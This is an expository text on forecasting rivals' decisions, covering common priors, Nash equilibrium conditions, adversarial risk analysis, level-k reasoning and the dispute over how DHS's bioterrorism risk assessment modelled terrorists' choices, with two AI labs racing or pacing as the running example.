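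Joint coherence can be much stricter than common knowledge of rationality. Nau and McCardle show this with a game from Bernheim, presented here as a story about an intruder and a guard who each go north, go south or stay in the middle. The intruder wins 7 if they go to opposite ends, the guard wins 7 if they go to the same end, and the loser gets nothing. If only one of them stays in the middle, that player gets 5 and the other gets 2. If both do, they get 3 each. Going north is rationalizable for the intruder, who may expect the guard to go south because the guard expects the intruder to go south. The intruder would go south if he expected the guard to go north, and the guard would go north if he expected the intruder to go north, which completes the circle. Only both staying in the middle is jointly coherent. An observer who has placed the right bets collects money from the pair in any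 other outcome, with no risk of loss.

This approach derives the common prior, because players who leave the observer no sure profit must act as if they shared one. It is less clear that they have any reason to care about the observer's profit. An individual avoids a sure loss because she would have to pay it. When two rivals jointly face a sure loss, each can hope that the other will pay, and lab A might welcome B's loss. The observer can also profit from any open disagreement. If A would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a safety test fails, and B would sell the same ticket for 40 cents, the observer can buy from B, sell to A and make 30 cents. Someone who thinks that honest people can disagree about safety tests will not regard that profit as proof that either lab is irrational.

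The bets also treat the labs' payoffs as amounts that can be transferred like money, which is doubtful when those payoffs include the risk of disaster. And Nau and McCardle themselves don't think players should be required to have exact probabilities. Under that requirement, players would have to agree on a particular correlated equilibrium just to avoid being exploited, and might spend more effort on that than on choosing what to do.

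### What Nash equilibrium requires

In a correlated equilibrium, each player is uncertain about what the others expect. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, found that removing this uncertainty is the main step towards Nash equilibrium. They call a player's probabilities about what the others will do a "conjecture", and they say a player "knows" something if the player gives it probability 1.

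If two players each know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know the other's conjecture, then their conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. This requires neither a common prior nor common knowledge. For example, B has to know A's conjecture, but A does not have to know that B knows it.

The two-lab game illustrates the proof. Suppose A gives B a 0.6 chance of pacing, so A thinks B might pace or might not. Since A knows that B is rational and knows B's conjecture, both actions must be best responses to that conjecture. This requires B to give A exactly a 2/3 chance of pacing. But then B also thinks A might do either, and the same argument from B's side requires A's conjecture to be 2/3, which contradicts the assumed 0.6. The conditions can all hold only if both conjectures are 0, both are 2/3 or both are 1.

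Under the theorem, the labs' conjectures are in equilibrium, but their actions may not be. If both conjectures are 2/3, each lab is indifferent between pacing and racing, so A may pace while B races. An observer could not then predict from the labs' reasoning which of the four outcomes to expect.

The conditions are stricter with three or more players, who must share a common prior and have common knowledge of their conjectures. The payoffs and the players' rationality still don't have to be common knowledge, as long as each player knows the payoffs and that the others are rational. Having three players creates two difficulties. Labs A and B may disagree about lab C, which leaves no single probability of C pacing to put into the equilibrium. C's conjecture also covers A and B together, and C may think their choices are linked.

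Aumann and Brandenburger give an example of such a link. Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Matt can take a sure 2, or gamble on getting 3 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Everyone thinks Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to choose heads or tails, but Matt's information makes him 75% confident that they will match, so he expects 2.25 from the gamble and takes it. If their choices were independent, as they are in a Nash equilibrium, the gamble would be worth only 1.5 and Matt would take the sure 2. The three share a prior, their rationality is common knowledge and each knows the others' conjectures, but these conditions don't guarantee a Nash equilibrium because the conjectures are not common knowledge.

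A player can expect two others' choices to be correlated without supposing that they conspire. Aumann imagines two players who went to the same business school, and a third who doesn't know what the school teaches. The third player may reasonably expect the other two to act alike without knowing what they will do. A lab watching two rivals that have read the same alarming test results is in a similar position, and would be wrong to treat their choices as independent.

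An actor might learn a rival's conjecture by knowing what information the rival has, or from public statements. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about customers, though they don't want to make too much of the story. Treasury Secretary Bessent came close to stating a conjecture publicly when he announced that China would not pause. If the two countries' payoffs resemble those of the two labs, and the Chinese government took him at his word, it should have expected the United States to race and concluded that it should race too. But politicians also make such statements to justify what they already want to do, so a rival may doubt that the statements reveal the real conjecture.

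### The dispute over common priors

The test that the even forecast failed depends on the assumption of a common prior. Aumann defends this assumption by contrasting probabilities with preferences. He argues that economists let each person have their own tastes because nobody can be mistaken about them, but people criticize probability estimates as biased or wishful and seek expert advice to improve them. Aumann concludes that probabilities should depend on information, and that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He also counts a person's experience as information, which makes the assumption easier to accept but harder to test.

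Aumann also argues that theorists can conclude too little without assuming common priors. With different priors, two rational players can both expect to win 3 from the same zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because each is confident of outguessing the other. Aumann thinks this hides the conflict that game theory is supposed to study. That is a good reason for a theorist to prefer common priors, but it matters less to a forecaster, who would very much want to know if both sides expect to win.

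Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, took up Aumann's question of why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, attacked the model itself and Aumann's claim that equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of the Bayesian view. Gul sees two ways to read the prior and argues that neither supports the claim. If the prior is just a way to write down what the players now believe about each other, there was no earlier stage, and it is meaningless to say that the players agreed at it. If the earlier stage was real, each player must once have had probabilities for its own future actions, which Gul considers foreign to Bayesian theory, and there is still no obvious reason for the players to have started with the same probabilities. The objection applies naturally to the two labs, because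 nobody can point to a time when they had identical information and no plans.

In his reply the same year, Aumann argued that common knowledge of rationality implies common priors, because rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs (summarized in Hanson, 2006). Hanson lists Morris and Gul among those who don't find this compelling. *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) also treats common priors as the controversial assumption on which Aumann's result depends.

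Others have tried to defend the assumption. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, answer the first half of Gul's objection by restating the assumption without an earlier stage. Their version is a condition on the players' current beliefs, roughly that the players can't agree to disagree. Hanson's own argument is that Bayesians whose priors differ must also disagree about how they came to have them. If lab A's leaders think they are more optimistic than lab B's only because of an accident unrelated to the facts, they will find it hard to keep treating their optimism as the better guide.

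Whether it is reasonable to assume that two real labs share a common prior depends on why they disagree. If B is more optimistic than A because of private test results, the assumption is reasonable, and B's optimism should move A's forecast once A hears of it. If B is more optimistic because its founders are optimistic by temperament, A may leave its forecast unchanged. Under a common prior, probabilities that are common knowledge must be equal. So if labs have argued in public for years, understand each other's positions and still disagree, that is evidence against the assumption, at least for the question they are arguing about.

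### What a Bayesian must accept

A Bayesian who rejects common priors can keep the even forecast, but only by holding specific beliefs about the labs. Suppose an observer thinks that each lab is equally likely to be an optimist, which gives its rival a 90% chance of pacing, or a pessimist, which gives it 10%, and that the two labs' outlooks are independent. Optimists pace and pessimists race, so each of the four outcomes has a probability of 25%. Every lab plays a best response to its beliefs, and the labs' rationality can be common knowledge. But the observer must think that labs that pace are badly overconfident, since they put the chance that their rival paces at 90% and the observer puts it at 50%. The observer can look for evidence of this overconfidence, for example in what the labs tell their boards about each other.

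No such story can justify a positive *p* when a lone racer gets 5 and the forecaster is certain of B's payoffs and rationality. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* points out more generally that dropping the common prior does not make every outcome possible. A forecaster who thinks that two rational labs know the payoffs and each other's forecasts must still conclude that those forecasts are 0, 2/3 or 1 in the original game, because the two-player theorem does not assume a common prior.

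In the original game, even a Bayesian who accepts a common prior can give lab B any probability of pacing. For any *p*, a forecast that assigns *p* to joint pacing and the rest to joint racing satisfies all of Aumann's conditions. Lab A can also give B any probability of pacing. For instance, suppose the prior assigns 55% to joint pacing, 27% to A racing alone and 18% to joint racing. If A's information then leads it to race, it does so while giving B a 60% chance of pacing.

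Aumann complained that Kadane and Larkey ignored how rational players reason about each other, which led them to conclude that Bayesian theory implies nothing about what players will expect and that one must turn to fields like psychology. He was right about joint forecasts, at least for players who share a prior. But Kadane and Larkey's conclusion holds for the single number that lab A needs in this game. The theorems allow every value, so A has to choose one by finding out what B's leaders want and what they expect A to do.

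## Deriving the probabilities from a model of the rival

Lab A can only partly know what lab B's leaders want and what they expect A to do. In adversarial risk analysis, the analyst models B's decision, puts probabilities on the parts she does not know, and uses them to calculate the probability that B will choose each action. David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks introduced the method in 2009 in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, present it as the formal procedure that Kadane and Larkey's approach lacked for arriving at its probabilities.

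### The calculation

For the two labs, the method has four steps:

1. Write down B's decision as B would see it, with its options and payoffs.
2. Put a probability distribution on everything in that decision that A does not know, such as B's payoffs and B's beliefs about A.
3. Draw one value at random for each unknown, and find B's best action given those values.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of draws in which B paces is A's probability that B will pace.

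Lab A then treats B's choice as a chance node with this probability and picks its own best action.

Suppose A knows all of B's payoffs except *t*, the payoff from racing alone, which was 3 in the original game. A thinks *t* is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 5. A also does not know *q*, the probability that B gives to A pacing, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. B expects 4*q* from pacing and *tq* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so it paces when *q* is above 2/(6 − *t*). If the first draw is *t* = 2.5 and *q* = 0.7, the threshold is 0.57 and B paces. If the second draw is *t* = 3.5 with the same *q*, the threshold is 0.8 and B races.

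This example is simple enough to solve without random draws. When *t* is below 4, B paces with probability 1 − 2/(6 − *t*). When *t* is above 4, B races whatever it believes. Averaging over all values of *t* gives

*p* = (1/3) × ∫₂⁴ [1 − 2/(6 − *t*)] d*t* = (2 − 2 ln 2)/3 ≈ 0.20.

With *t* fixed at 3, the same ignorance about B's beliefs gave a 1/3 probability that B would pace. The forecast is lower now mainly because pacing is irrational for B at a third of the possible values of *t*. If A's payoffs are the original ones, A expects about 0.8 from pacing and 2.2 from racing, so it should race.

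Rios and colleagues apply the method to a larger problem, in which the US Department of Homeland Security decides whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. The department thinks there are two kinds of potential hijacker, and gives an 80% chance to the kind that can reason about the department's decision. In 10,000 random draws, this kind attacks 84% of the time and the other kind 39%. The forecast probability of an attack is therefore 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75. At that probability, marshals are worth 74 to the department, and doing without them is worth 46. With these payoffs, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attack is above about 0.31, so the department could be badly wrong about the 0.75 and still make the right decision.

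The analyst may also be unsure how the rival reasons. Banks and colleagues call this "concept uncertainty" and distinguish it from uncertainty about the rival's payoffs and beliefs and uncertainty about what will happen once both sides have chosen. In the rare-book auction, Daphne does not know whether Apollo will compute an equilibrium bid or offer some fraction of what the book is worth to him. She can assign a probability to each possibility, as the department did with its two kinds of hijacker.

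### Doing without a common prior

Harsanyi's theory handles the same uncertainty by giving each player a "type", which includes everything the player knows privately, and assuming that all players share a common prior over these types. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, every type of every player chooses a best response to what the other players' types do, given that prior.

In the lab game, this leads to a different forecast. Suppose it is common knowledge that each lab's payoff from racing alone is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 5, independently of the other's. A lab that expects its rival to pace with probability *q* will pace only if its own *t* is below 6 − 2/*q*. If *q* is above 1/2, the lab paces with probability (4 − 2/*q*)/3. Otherwise it always races. The two labs are in the same position, so in equilibrium the probability that each paces should equal *q*. But it is always lower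 unless *q* is 0. For example, if each lab expects the other to pace with probability 0.8, each will pace with probability 0.5. The only equilibrium is therefore for both labs to race, and *p* is 0 instead of 0.20.

The two forecasts use the same distribution for *t*, so the difference comes from B's beliefs. In equilibrium, B knows how tempted A might be and concludes that A will race. In the earlier calculation, A allowed for the possibility that B had concluded otherwise, perhaps because B trusts A's public statements. A forecaster should prefer the forecast of 0 if B has studied A closely and reasons carefully, and a higher one if B might have misjudged A.

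Rios and colleagues consider the common prior unrealistic in counterterrorism, where opponents hide what they think. They go too far in adding that players would have to disclose their beliefs to each other to compute a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, since players might learn a shared distribution from long experience of each other. But two labs deciding for the first time whether to pace have no such experience. Game theorists have proposed versions of Bayesian games without a common prior, though according to *Insider threat modeling* these "have not caught on". According to *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019), a practical reason to prefer the newer method is that an analyst who advises one player does not have to solve the problem for all of them.

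The method still gives a *p* of 0 if A is sure that *t* is above 4, as Harsanyi would want.

### When the rival moves second

If B sees A's choice before making its own, A no longer needs a distribution for *q*. If A paces, B gets 4 from pacing and *t* from racing, so B paces if *t* is below 4, which has probability 2/3. If A races, B races too, as in the original game. Pacing is therefore worth 4 × 2/3, or about 2.67, to A, and racing is worth 2. A should pace here but race when the labs choose simultaneously, even though its uncertainty about B's payoffs is the same in both cases.

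Here adversarial risk analysis and Harsanyi's theory give the same answer. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Sequential Games* (2019) explains that one can treat each random draw as a type of attacker and the distribution of draws as the prior over types. The calculation is the same, but in adversarial risk analysis the analyst regards the distribution as her own opinion rather than a prior that both sides share. When the players choose at the same time, the two methods can disagree, as they did about the labs.

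The sequential version is useful for measuring deterrence. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues give an example in which an attacker sees whether a target has defenses. They put distributions on how satisfied the attacker is with the status quo and how likely he thinks he is to succeed. From these, they derive a probability of attack of 0.92 if the target is undefended and 0.43 if it is defended.

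The method also applies when the second mover is not an enemy. *Incentivising Personalised Colorectal Cancer Screening* (2025) uses it to help a policymaker choose an incentive for screening. The policymaker does not know how a citizen weighs the benefits and drawbacks, so she models the citizen's decision and estimates the probability that the citizen will accept each offer.

The problem becomes harder again when the second mover can learn from the first move. In another example from Rios and colleagues, a defender has secretly divided her resources equally between two sites. She can move some of them while an attacker watches, and he then chooses which site to attack. She thinks he overestimates how much she has at Site 1. Her best move is to shift 15% of her total resources from Site 1 to Site 2, which leaves Site 2 with 65%. She then estimates a 94% chance that he will attack Site 2,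 because he still thinks it is the weaker one. The chance that the attack fails rises from 50% to about 63%. If she moved much more, he would start to suspect that Site 1 was now weaker.

To find this answer, the defender has to model what the attacker infers from her move. That depends on how he thinks she chooses her moves, which in turn depends on what he thinks she expects from him. Rios and colleagues end this chain with a rule of thumb, in which the imagined attacker at the last step picks the site he thinks had fewer resources after the move, without considering what the move reveals. Lab A would face a similar problem if B might take A's pacing as a sign that A had fallen behind.

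### Where to stop

The 0.20 forecast allowed B to hold any belief about A, but B could do the same calculation. If B is just as unsure about A's payoffs and beliefs, it will give A a 0.20 probability of pacing. Even with *t* at its lowest value of 2, B will pace only if that probability is above 1/2. So B never paces, and this extra level of reasoning should lower A's forecast from 0.20 to 0.

A can always add another level, which is the regress Myerson described. Rios and colleagues stop with an uninformative distribution where the analyst's information runs out, then check whether the recommendation depends on it. In the marshals example, the department has no idea what the hijackers think it expects of them, so it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) also models uncertainty about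 the other side's beliefs. The defender of a computer network does not know where an attacker expects to find detectors, so she averages over randomly drawn beliefs, including mistaken ones about how many detectors there are.

Lab A's decision to race passes this check. Even if B were certain that A would pace, it would still race whenever *t* was above 4, so *p* would be only 2/3. No other belief would make B more likely to pace. A prefers pacing only if *p* is above 2/3, so as long as B chooses best responses, A's adviser can recommend racing without settling how many levels B uses. A government that wants to predict B's choice still has a problem, because *p* could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. If A knew that *t* was below 4, B's belief could move *p* from 0 to 1. The recommendation would then fail the check, and Rios and colleagues would advise A to gather more information.

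Level-k reasoning is another way to end the chain. The economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed it in the 1990s. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, and each higher level best-responds to the level below. Suppose a level-0 lab keeps a public promise to pace, whatever its payoffs. With *t* still between 2 and 5, the forecast for each level is as follows.

| Lab B's level | Probability that B gives to A pacing | When B paces | A's probability that B paces |
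| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none needed | always | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | *t* below 4 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | *t* below 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | never | 0 |

These results depend heavily on the level-0 rule. If a level-0 lab tossed a coin instead of keeping its promise, a level-1 lab would give its rival a 1/2 probability of pacing and would already race for every value of *t* above 2. The analyst therefore has to justify both the level-0 rule and the number of levels. She also needs more information at each level. According to Banks and colleagues, at level 1 she needs the rival's payoffs, his view of how the possible actions would turn out, and his beliefs about what she will do. At level 2, she derives those beliefs from three further judgments about how he sees her. Banks and colleagues add that people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess, which limits how many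 levels an analyst has to consider.

An analyst who can't decide how a rival reasons can average over several possibilities. Banks and colleagues give the example of an opponent who is equally likely to seek a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, to be at level 0 or to be at level 1. With the promise-keeping rule, the probabilities that lab B paces in these three cases are 0, 1 and 2/3. The average is 0.56, so A should race. If A rules out the equilibrium-seeker and splits its belief evenly between the other two, the average is 0.83, so A should pace. A's adviser can no longer rely on the passed check, because a level-0 lab might pace when pacing is not its best response.

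If the rival acts repeatedly, the analyst can learn how he reasons. Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Traversal*, simulate a commander who takes a convoy through a city and gains something at each new intersection. At each turn, an insurgent can reduce the gain at one neighboring intersection by 30%. A level-0 insurgent picks the best intersection. A level-1 insurgent expects the commander to avoid that one, so he usually picks the second-best. The commander initially considers the two types equally likely and updates her view as she sees the gains. When there was an insurgent, her total was usually between 30 and 40, and taking him into account raised it by nearly 5 points. When there was none, her total was about 70, and wrongly assuming there was one lowered it by about as much. Every simulated insurgent was one of the two types she considered, so the improvement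 would probably be smaller against someone who reasoned differently.

Wang (2011), in *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis*, ends the chain of beliefs about beliefs by looking for forecasts that are consistent with each other, a method he calls "mirroring". The defender forecasts what the attacker will do and what he expects her to do. The first forecast must match his best responses to the second, and the second must match her best responses to the first. This is close to an equilibrium, but only the defender has to hold these beliefs. She then uses her forecast of the attacker to choose her action, which may differ from the one she thinks he expects.

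In Wang's example with two roads, mirroring and Bayes-Nash equilibrium give almost the same forecast, although he considers them fundamentally different. The probability of an attack on the first road is 0.300 under mirroring and, averaged over the attacker's types, 0.301 under Bayes-Nash equilibrium. In the lab game, if A also thinks that B regards A's payoff from racing alone as anywhere from 2 to 5, both methods give a *p* of 0. Mirroring removes the common prior, but it still requires the rival to reason all the way to a consistent answer, which is a strong assumption about a rival that might take promises at face value.

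### Are payoffs and beliefs easier to judge?

A critic can object that lab A has only replaced its guess about *p* with guesses about *t* and *q*. The 0.20 forecast also depends on an assumption that is easy to overlook, that B's payoffs and beliefs are independent. A different relation between them can change *p* even if the ranges for *t* and *q* stay the same. Suppose that the more B would gain from racing alone, the less it expects A to pace, so that *q* falls steadily from 1 to 0 as *t* rises from 2 to 5. B then paces whenever *t* is below 3, and *p* is 1/3. If *q* instead rises steadily from 0 to 1 as *t* rises, B never paces, and *p* is 0.

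Defenders of the method reply that people know more about a rival's payoffs and beliefs than about its next move. A financial analyst might have a good idea of what B would earn from a lead, and someone who talks to B's managers might know whether they trust A. Neither has to predict B's decision. Ríos Insua and colleagues argue that smaller questions like these are easier to answer, make the assumptions behind a forecast explicit and can be divided among experts. They concede that direct judgment can do better when the expert's information is very precise.

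They also present a simulation as evidence that the method gives more precise estimates. They represent direct judgment by drawing attack probabilities at random, which gives a variance of about 0.056, compared with about 0.00002 for the derived forecasts. But they calculate each derived forecast from 10,000 draws using the same distributions, so the smaller variance measures only how much the result changes from one set of draws to another. With a million draws it would be a hundred times smaller, even if the distributions were completely wrong about the attacker.

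In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people in April 2019 to predict three decisions over the next 30 days: whether Theresa May would call elections, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition. Participants first gave a direct probability for each decision, then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the person would act and the person's actual chance of success. About 30% of the direct forecasts contradicted these later answers, for example by calling an action unlikely when its estimated chance of success was above the person's minimum.

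Gomez and colleagues used the later answers to calculate new forecasts. They scored each forecast by its squared difference from the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. One formula treated the answers as exact and so predicted that the person would certainly act whenever the chance of success was above the minimum. Its forecasts did worse than the direct ones. Three other formulas, which allowed for uncertainty about the answers or for errors in the person's choice, did better than the direct forecasts. This supports using distributions for a rival's payoffs and beliefs instead of single best guesses.

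The support for the method as a whole is weaker. There were only three events, and about half of the calculated forecasts scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Some of the improvement may also have come from making forecasts less extreme. One of the three successful formulas cannot produce a probability below 0.27 or above 0.73, and another moved the forecasts of people who knew little about the subject towards 0.5. Less extreme forecasts can improve overconfident forecasters' scores even if they learn nothing about the rival. A comparison with direct forecasts moved equally far towards 0.5 would help to separate this effect from any benefit of modelling the rival.

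Thinking about the other person's decision may still have helped. After answering the detailed questions, participants could revise their direct forecasts. About 30% did so, without using a formula, and their scores improved by an average of 0.05.

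## A test in practice: terrorists as chance events or as decision makers

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which modeled terrorists' choices as chance nodes. A committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the assessment and in 2008 told the department not to base decisions on it until the department corrected a list of deficiencies. One of the committee's main complaints was that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, choose their attacks. The department and several risk analysts disagreed for several years about how much this matters.

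### An attack in seventeen stages

A presidential directive of April 2004 required the department to assess biological threats every two years to guide biodefense spending. Its contractor, Battelle, took the method from nuclear reactor safety, where engineers use event trees to trace how a chain of failures could cause an accident. Every node in an event tree is a chance node. *Review of BTRA Modeling* (Washburn, 2007), a memo for the committee, explains that one can imagine starting at the root and picking a branch at random at each node until the consequences are known.

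The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* lists the tree's 17 stages. The terrorists decide how often to attack, then choose among eight kinds of target (such as large open buildings, the food supply or people who open letters), 28 biological agents and nine ways of spreading them. Further stages cover how they obtain, produce and transport the agent. The terrorists make the choices at 12 of the stages, and the authorities may detect or stop the attack at the other five. The tree has about a billion possible paths.

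Experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices just as they did for everything else, and these probabilities could depend on earlier stages. For example, the method of spreading an agent could depend on the frequency of attack, the target and the agent, so that stage alone could require 8,064 probabilities. But no stage covered which defenses the government had bought.

The main product was a ranking of the 28 agents by expected deaths. The department divided all the results by the total, so that the agents' average risks added up to 1. A reader could see that one agent was twice as risky as another, but not how many deaths to expect from either.

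### Why the choice of node matters

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose terrorists will use one of two agents. Agent 1 would kill 5,000 people and agent 2 would kill 4,000. Experts give an 80% chance that the terrorists will use agent 1, so expected deaths are 4,800. The government can afford a vaccine against agent 1 or better emergency care that would cut deaths from either agent by 30%, but not both.

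| | Vaccine against agent 1 | Better emergency care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths if terrorists use agent 1 | 500 | 3,500 |
| Deaths if terrorists use agent 2 | 4,000 | 2,800 |
| Expected deaths if the chance of agent 1 stays at 80% | 1,200 | 3,360 |
| Deaths if terrorists use the deadlier agent | 4,000 | 3,500 |

If the model treats the terrorists' choice as a chance node fixed at 80%, the vaccine looks far better. If it instead uses a decision node where terrorists pick the deadlier agent, they respond to the vaccine by switching to agent 2, so the government should improve emergency care.

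The committee therefore wrote in its draft report, quoted in DHS (2008), that the probability of a terrorist's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In an appendix, the National Academies also published the stronger view that static expert probabilities are an "untenable paradigm" because they make no sense when an attacker can watch the defender and react.

The committee also objected to expressing each agent's risk as a share of the total. In the example, better emergency care cuts expected deaths from both agents by 30%, but agent 1 accounts for 83% of them both before and after, so the shares don't show the improvement. DHS answered that the White House and other users wanted relative risks, and that it could easily restore the absolute figures.

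Five committee members made a weaker argument in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argue that if the method had been used before September 11, 2001, experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to planes as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. But most detailed scenarios have small probabilities, including most of those that later happen. If an analyst splits a 10% chance of a major attack among a thousand scenarios, each looks negligible, but the total is still 10%. The example does show that analysts shouldn't dismiss scenarios one at a time, although this applies to floods as much as to terrorist attacks.

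### The committee's three alternatives

The committee wanted DHS to explore models in addition to event trees, and the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes three such models.

The "Bioterrorist Decision Model" keeps much of the 2006 tree but turns each terrorist choice into a decision node, where the terrorists take the branch with the highest expected damage from that point on. Since the tree represents the problem from their side, the government's actions become chance nodes. Experts still estimate how likely it is that a production step will fail or that the police will intercept a shipment, but they no longer predict which agent the terrorists will choose. When the government changes its defenses, the analyst changes the probabilities of the chance events and solves the tree again.

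The second alternative is a defender-attacker-defender optimization. The government picks a set of defenses *d*, the attackers see it and pick an attack *a*, and the government then limits the damage with an effort *m*, using only what it has already bought. It can hand out anthrax vaccine after an attack only if there is a stockpile. The problem is to find

min over *d* of max over *a* of min over *m* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − mitigation(*d*, *a*, *m*)].

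To solve the problem, an analyst first finds the best clean-up for each combination of defense and attack, then the worst attack for each defense, and finally the defense whose worst attack does the least harm. In the two-agent example, that defense is better emergency care. The result is an equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

A third approach is to solve such a game while treating the costs as uncertain. In a smallpox example, the National Academies consider attacks ranging from none to a coordinated release in several cities, against four defenses that US officials had publicly discussed. Varying the costs at random produces a range of answers about how each side should play. The committee conceded that this version couldn't yet compare whole portfolios of defenses, and that nobody knew how long a problem of realistic size would take to solve. One committee member, David Banks, helped introduce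 adversarial risk analysis the following year.

These models need an objective for the terrorists. The committee assumed that they want to maximize roughly what the United States wants to minimize, and cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence. It added that if they want something else, the results are better for the defender. This is true of total deaths, because once better emergency care has limited the worst attack to 3,500 deaths, no choice by the terrorists can kill more than that. But this is only an upper limit, and a different defense could save more lives against the attack the terrorists are likely to make. If they would use agent 1 in any case, because it is the only one they know how to grow, the vaccine would have held deaths to 500.

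### The department's defense

In a long rebuttal of the draft, DHS complained that an interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete", and that the committee had known about the experts' probabilities from its first meeting. DHS also denied that the assessment had ignored the fact that terrorists are intelligent. The intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had discussed how terrorists make decisions and what they want. According to DHS, one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had argued at a meeting in February 2007 that analysts could capture all this in a single number.

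Pollock was right that an expert's 80% could be the result of careful thought about what the terrorists know and want. But other people can't recover that reasoning from the number, so they can't work out how it should change after the government buys a vaccine.

DHS had a better argument against the alternatives. To maximize damage, terrorists have to know which early choices in a plot will lead to the most deaths. The US government had spent a decade on models of such attacks and still couldn't always predict the consequences. A forecast of terrorists' choices depends on the consequences they expect, and DHS said the data for estimating those expectations did not exist. In the two-agent example, terrorists might doubt that the vaccine works and use agent 1 anyway.

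DHS also consulted outside specialists. In a letter attached to DHS (2008), Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a center for research on terrorism risk, reported the views of seven risk and decision analysts. Five agreed that event trees and similar probabilistic methods are useful for analyzing terrorism. The other two had reservations about using only these methods and wanted to add others. This was weak support for the 2006 assessment, which some of the seven did not know. The committee had also recommended additional models, so the two sides differed little on the general question.

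In a note accompanying the letter, Ezell and von Winterfeldt made the decision analyst's case that all probabilities are conditional on what the assessor knows. An analyst can assess how likely each attack is given the present defenses, then reassess when the defenses change. For example, they expected that protecting airliners against shoulder-fired missiles would deter terrorists from using such missiles at all. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues published a version of the argument in *Risk Analysis* in 2010, and again saw "no fundamental difference" between this kind of conditioning and the kind that engineers do.

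The argument works in the two-agent example. Suppose the experts reassess and put the chance that terrorists would still use agent 1 once there was a vaccine at only 10%. Expected deaths with the vaccine are then 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 4,000 = 3,650, which is more than the 3,360 with better emergency care. The event tree now favors emergency care, as the optimization does, without a decision node. The vaccine is the better purchase only if the chance that terrorists would stay with agent 1 is above about 18%. That chance is zero in the committee's models, and DHS's remarks about what terrorists can know are a reason to set it higher.

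However, the department has to reassess the probabilities before it buys a defense. Ezell and von Winterfeldt wrote of reassessing "once we introduce new defensive actions", but if the department waits until then, it will discover that terrorists have moved to agent 2 only after it has spent its money on agent 1. To choose well, it needs a new set of probabilities for every defense it might buy, and each set could contain thousands. Ezell and von Winterfeldt recommended decision trees for tracing such dependencies, which brings their position closer to the committee's.

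### An attacker who learns before choosing

Gerald Brown, another member of the committee, and the risk analyst Tony Cox replied to Ezell and colleagues in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They give an example in which the attacker does not react to the defenses.

An attacker who cares only about success has the resources for only one of two attacks. Both sides know that attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills 1 million people if there is no defense. The defender can protect heavily against one of the attacks, which reduces the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which reduces the deaths from either to 200,000.

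On present information B is the better choice for the attacker, so a conventional analysis gives B a probability of 1 and tells the defender to protect against B. But suppose the attacker can investigate B before choosing and find out for certain whether it will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker chooses B and succeeds. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the attacker turns to A and succeeds 30% of the time. The expected numbers of lives saved are

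- 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 if the defender protects only against B;
- 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 if the defender splits the defense.

Splitting saves 36,000 more lives. The conventional analysis fails because it predicts the attacker's choice from what the defender knows today, but the attacker will act on what it knows on the day of the attack.

The defender can still use subjective probabilities. A defender who knows that the attacker can investigate B can assign a 60% probability that the attacker will attack B and 40% that the attacker will attack A. This is an ordinary probability forecast and involves no equilibrium. A game theorist who calculated the attacker's best response from the original 30% and 60% would make the same mistake as the conventional risk analyst.

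The usual formula, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the harm, can also be misapplied. With no defense, a careless analyst would use 0.6 × 0.6 for B and 0.4 × 0.3 for A, and expect 480,000 deaths. The correct figure is 720,000, because this attacker chooses B only after learning that it will work, so the probability of success given that attack B occurs is 1.

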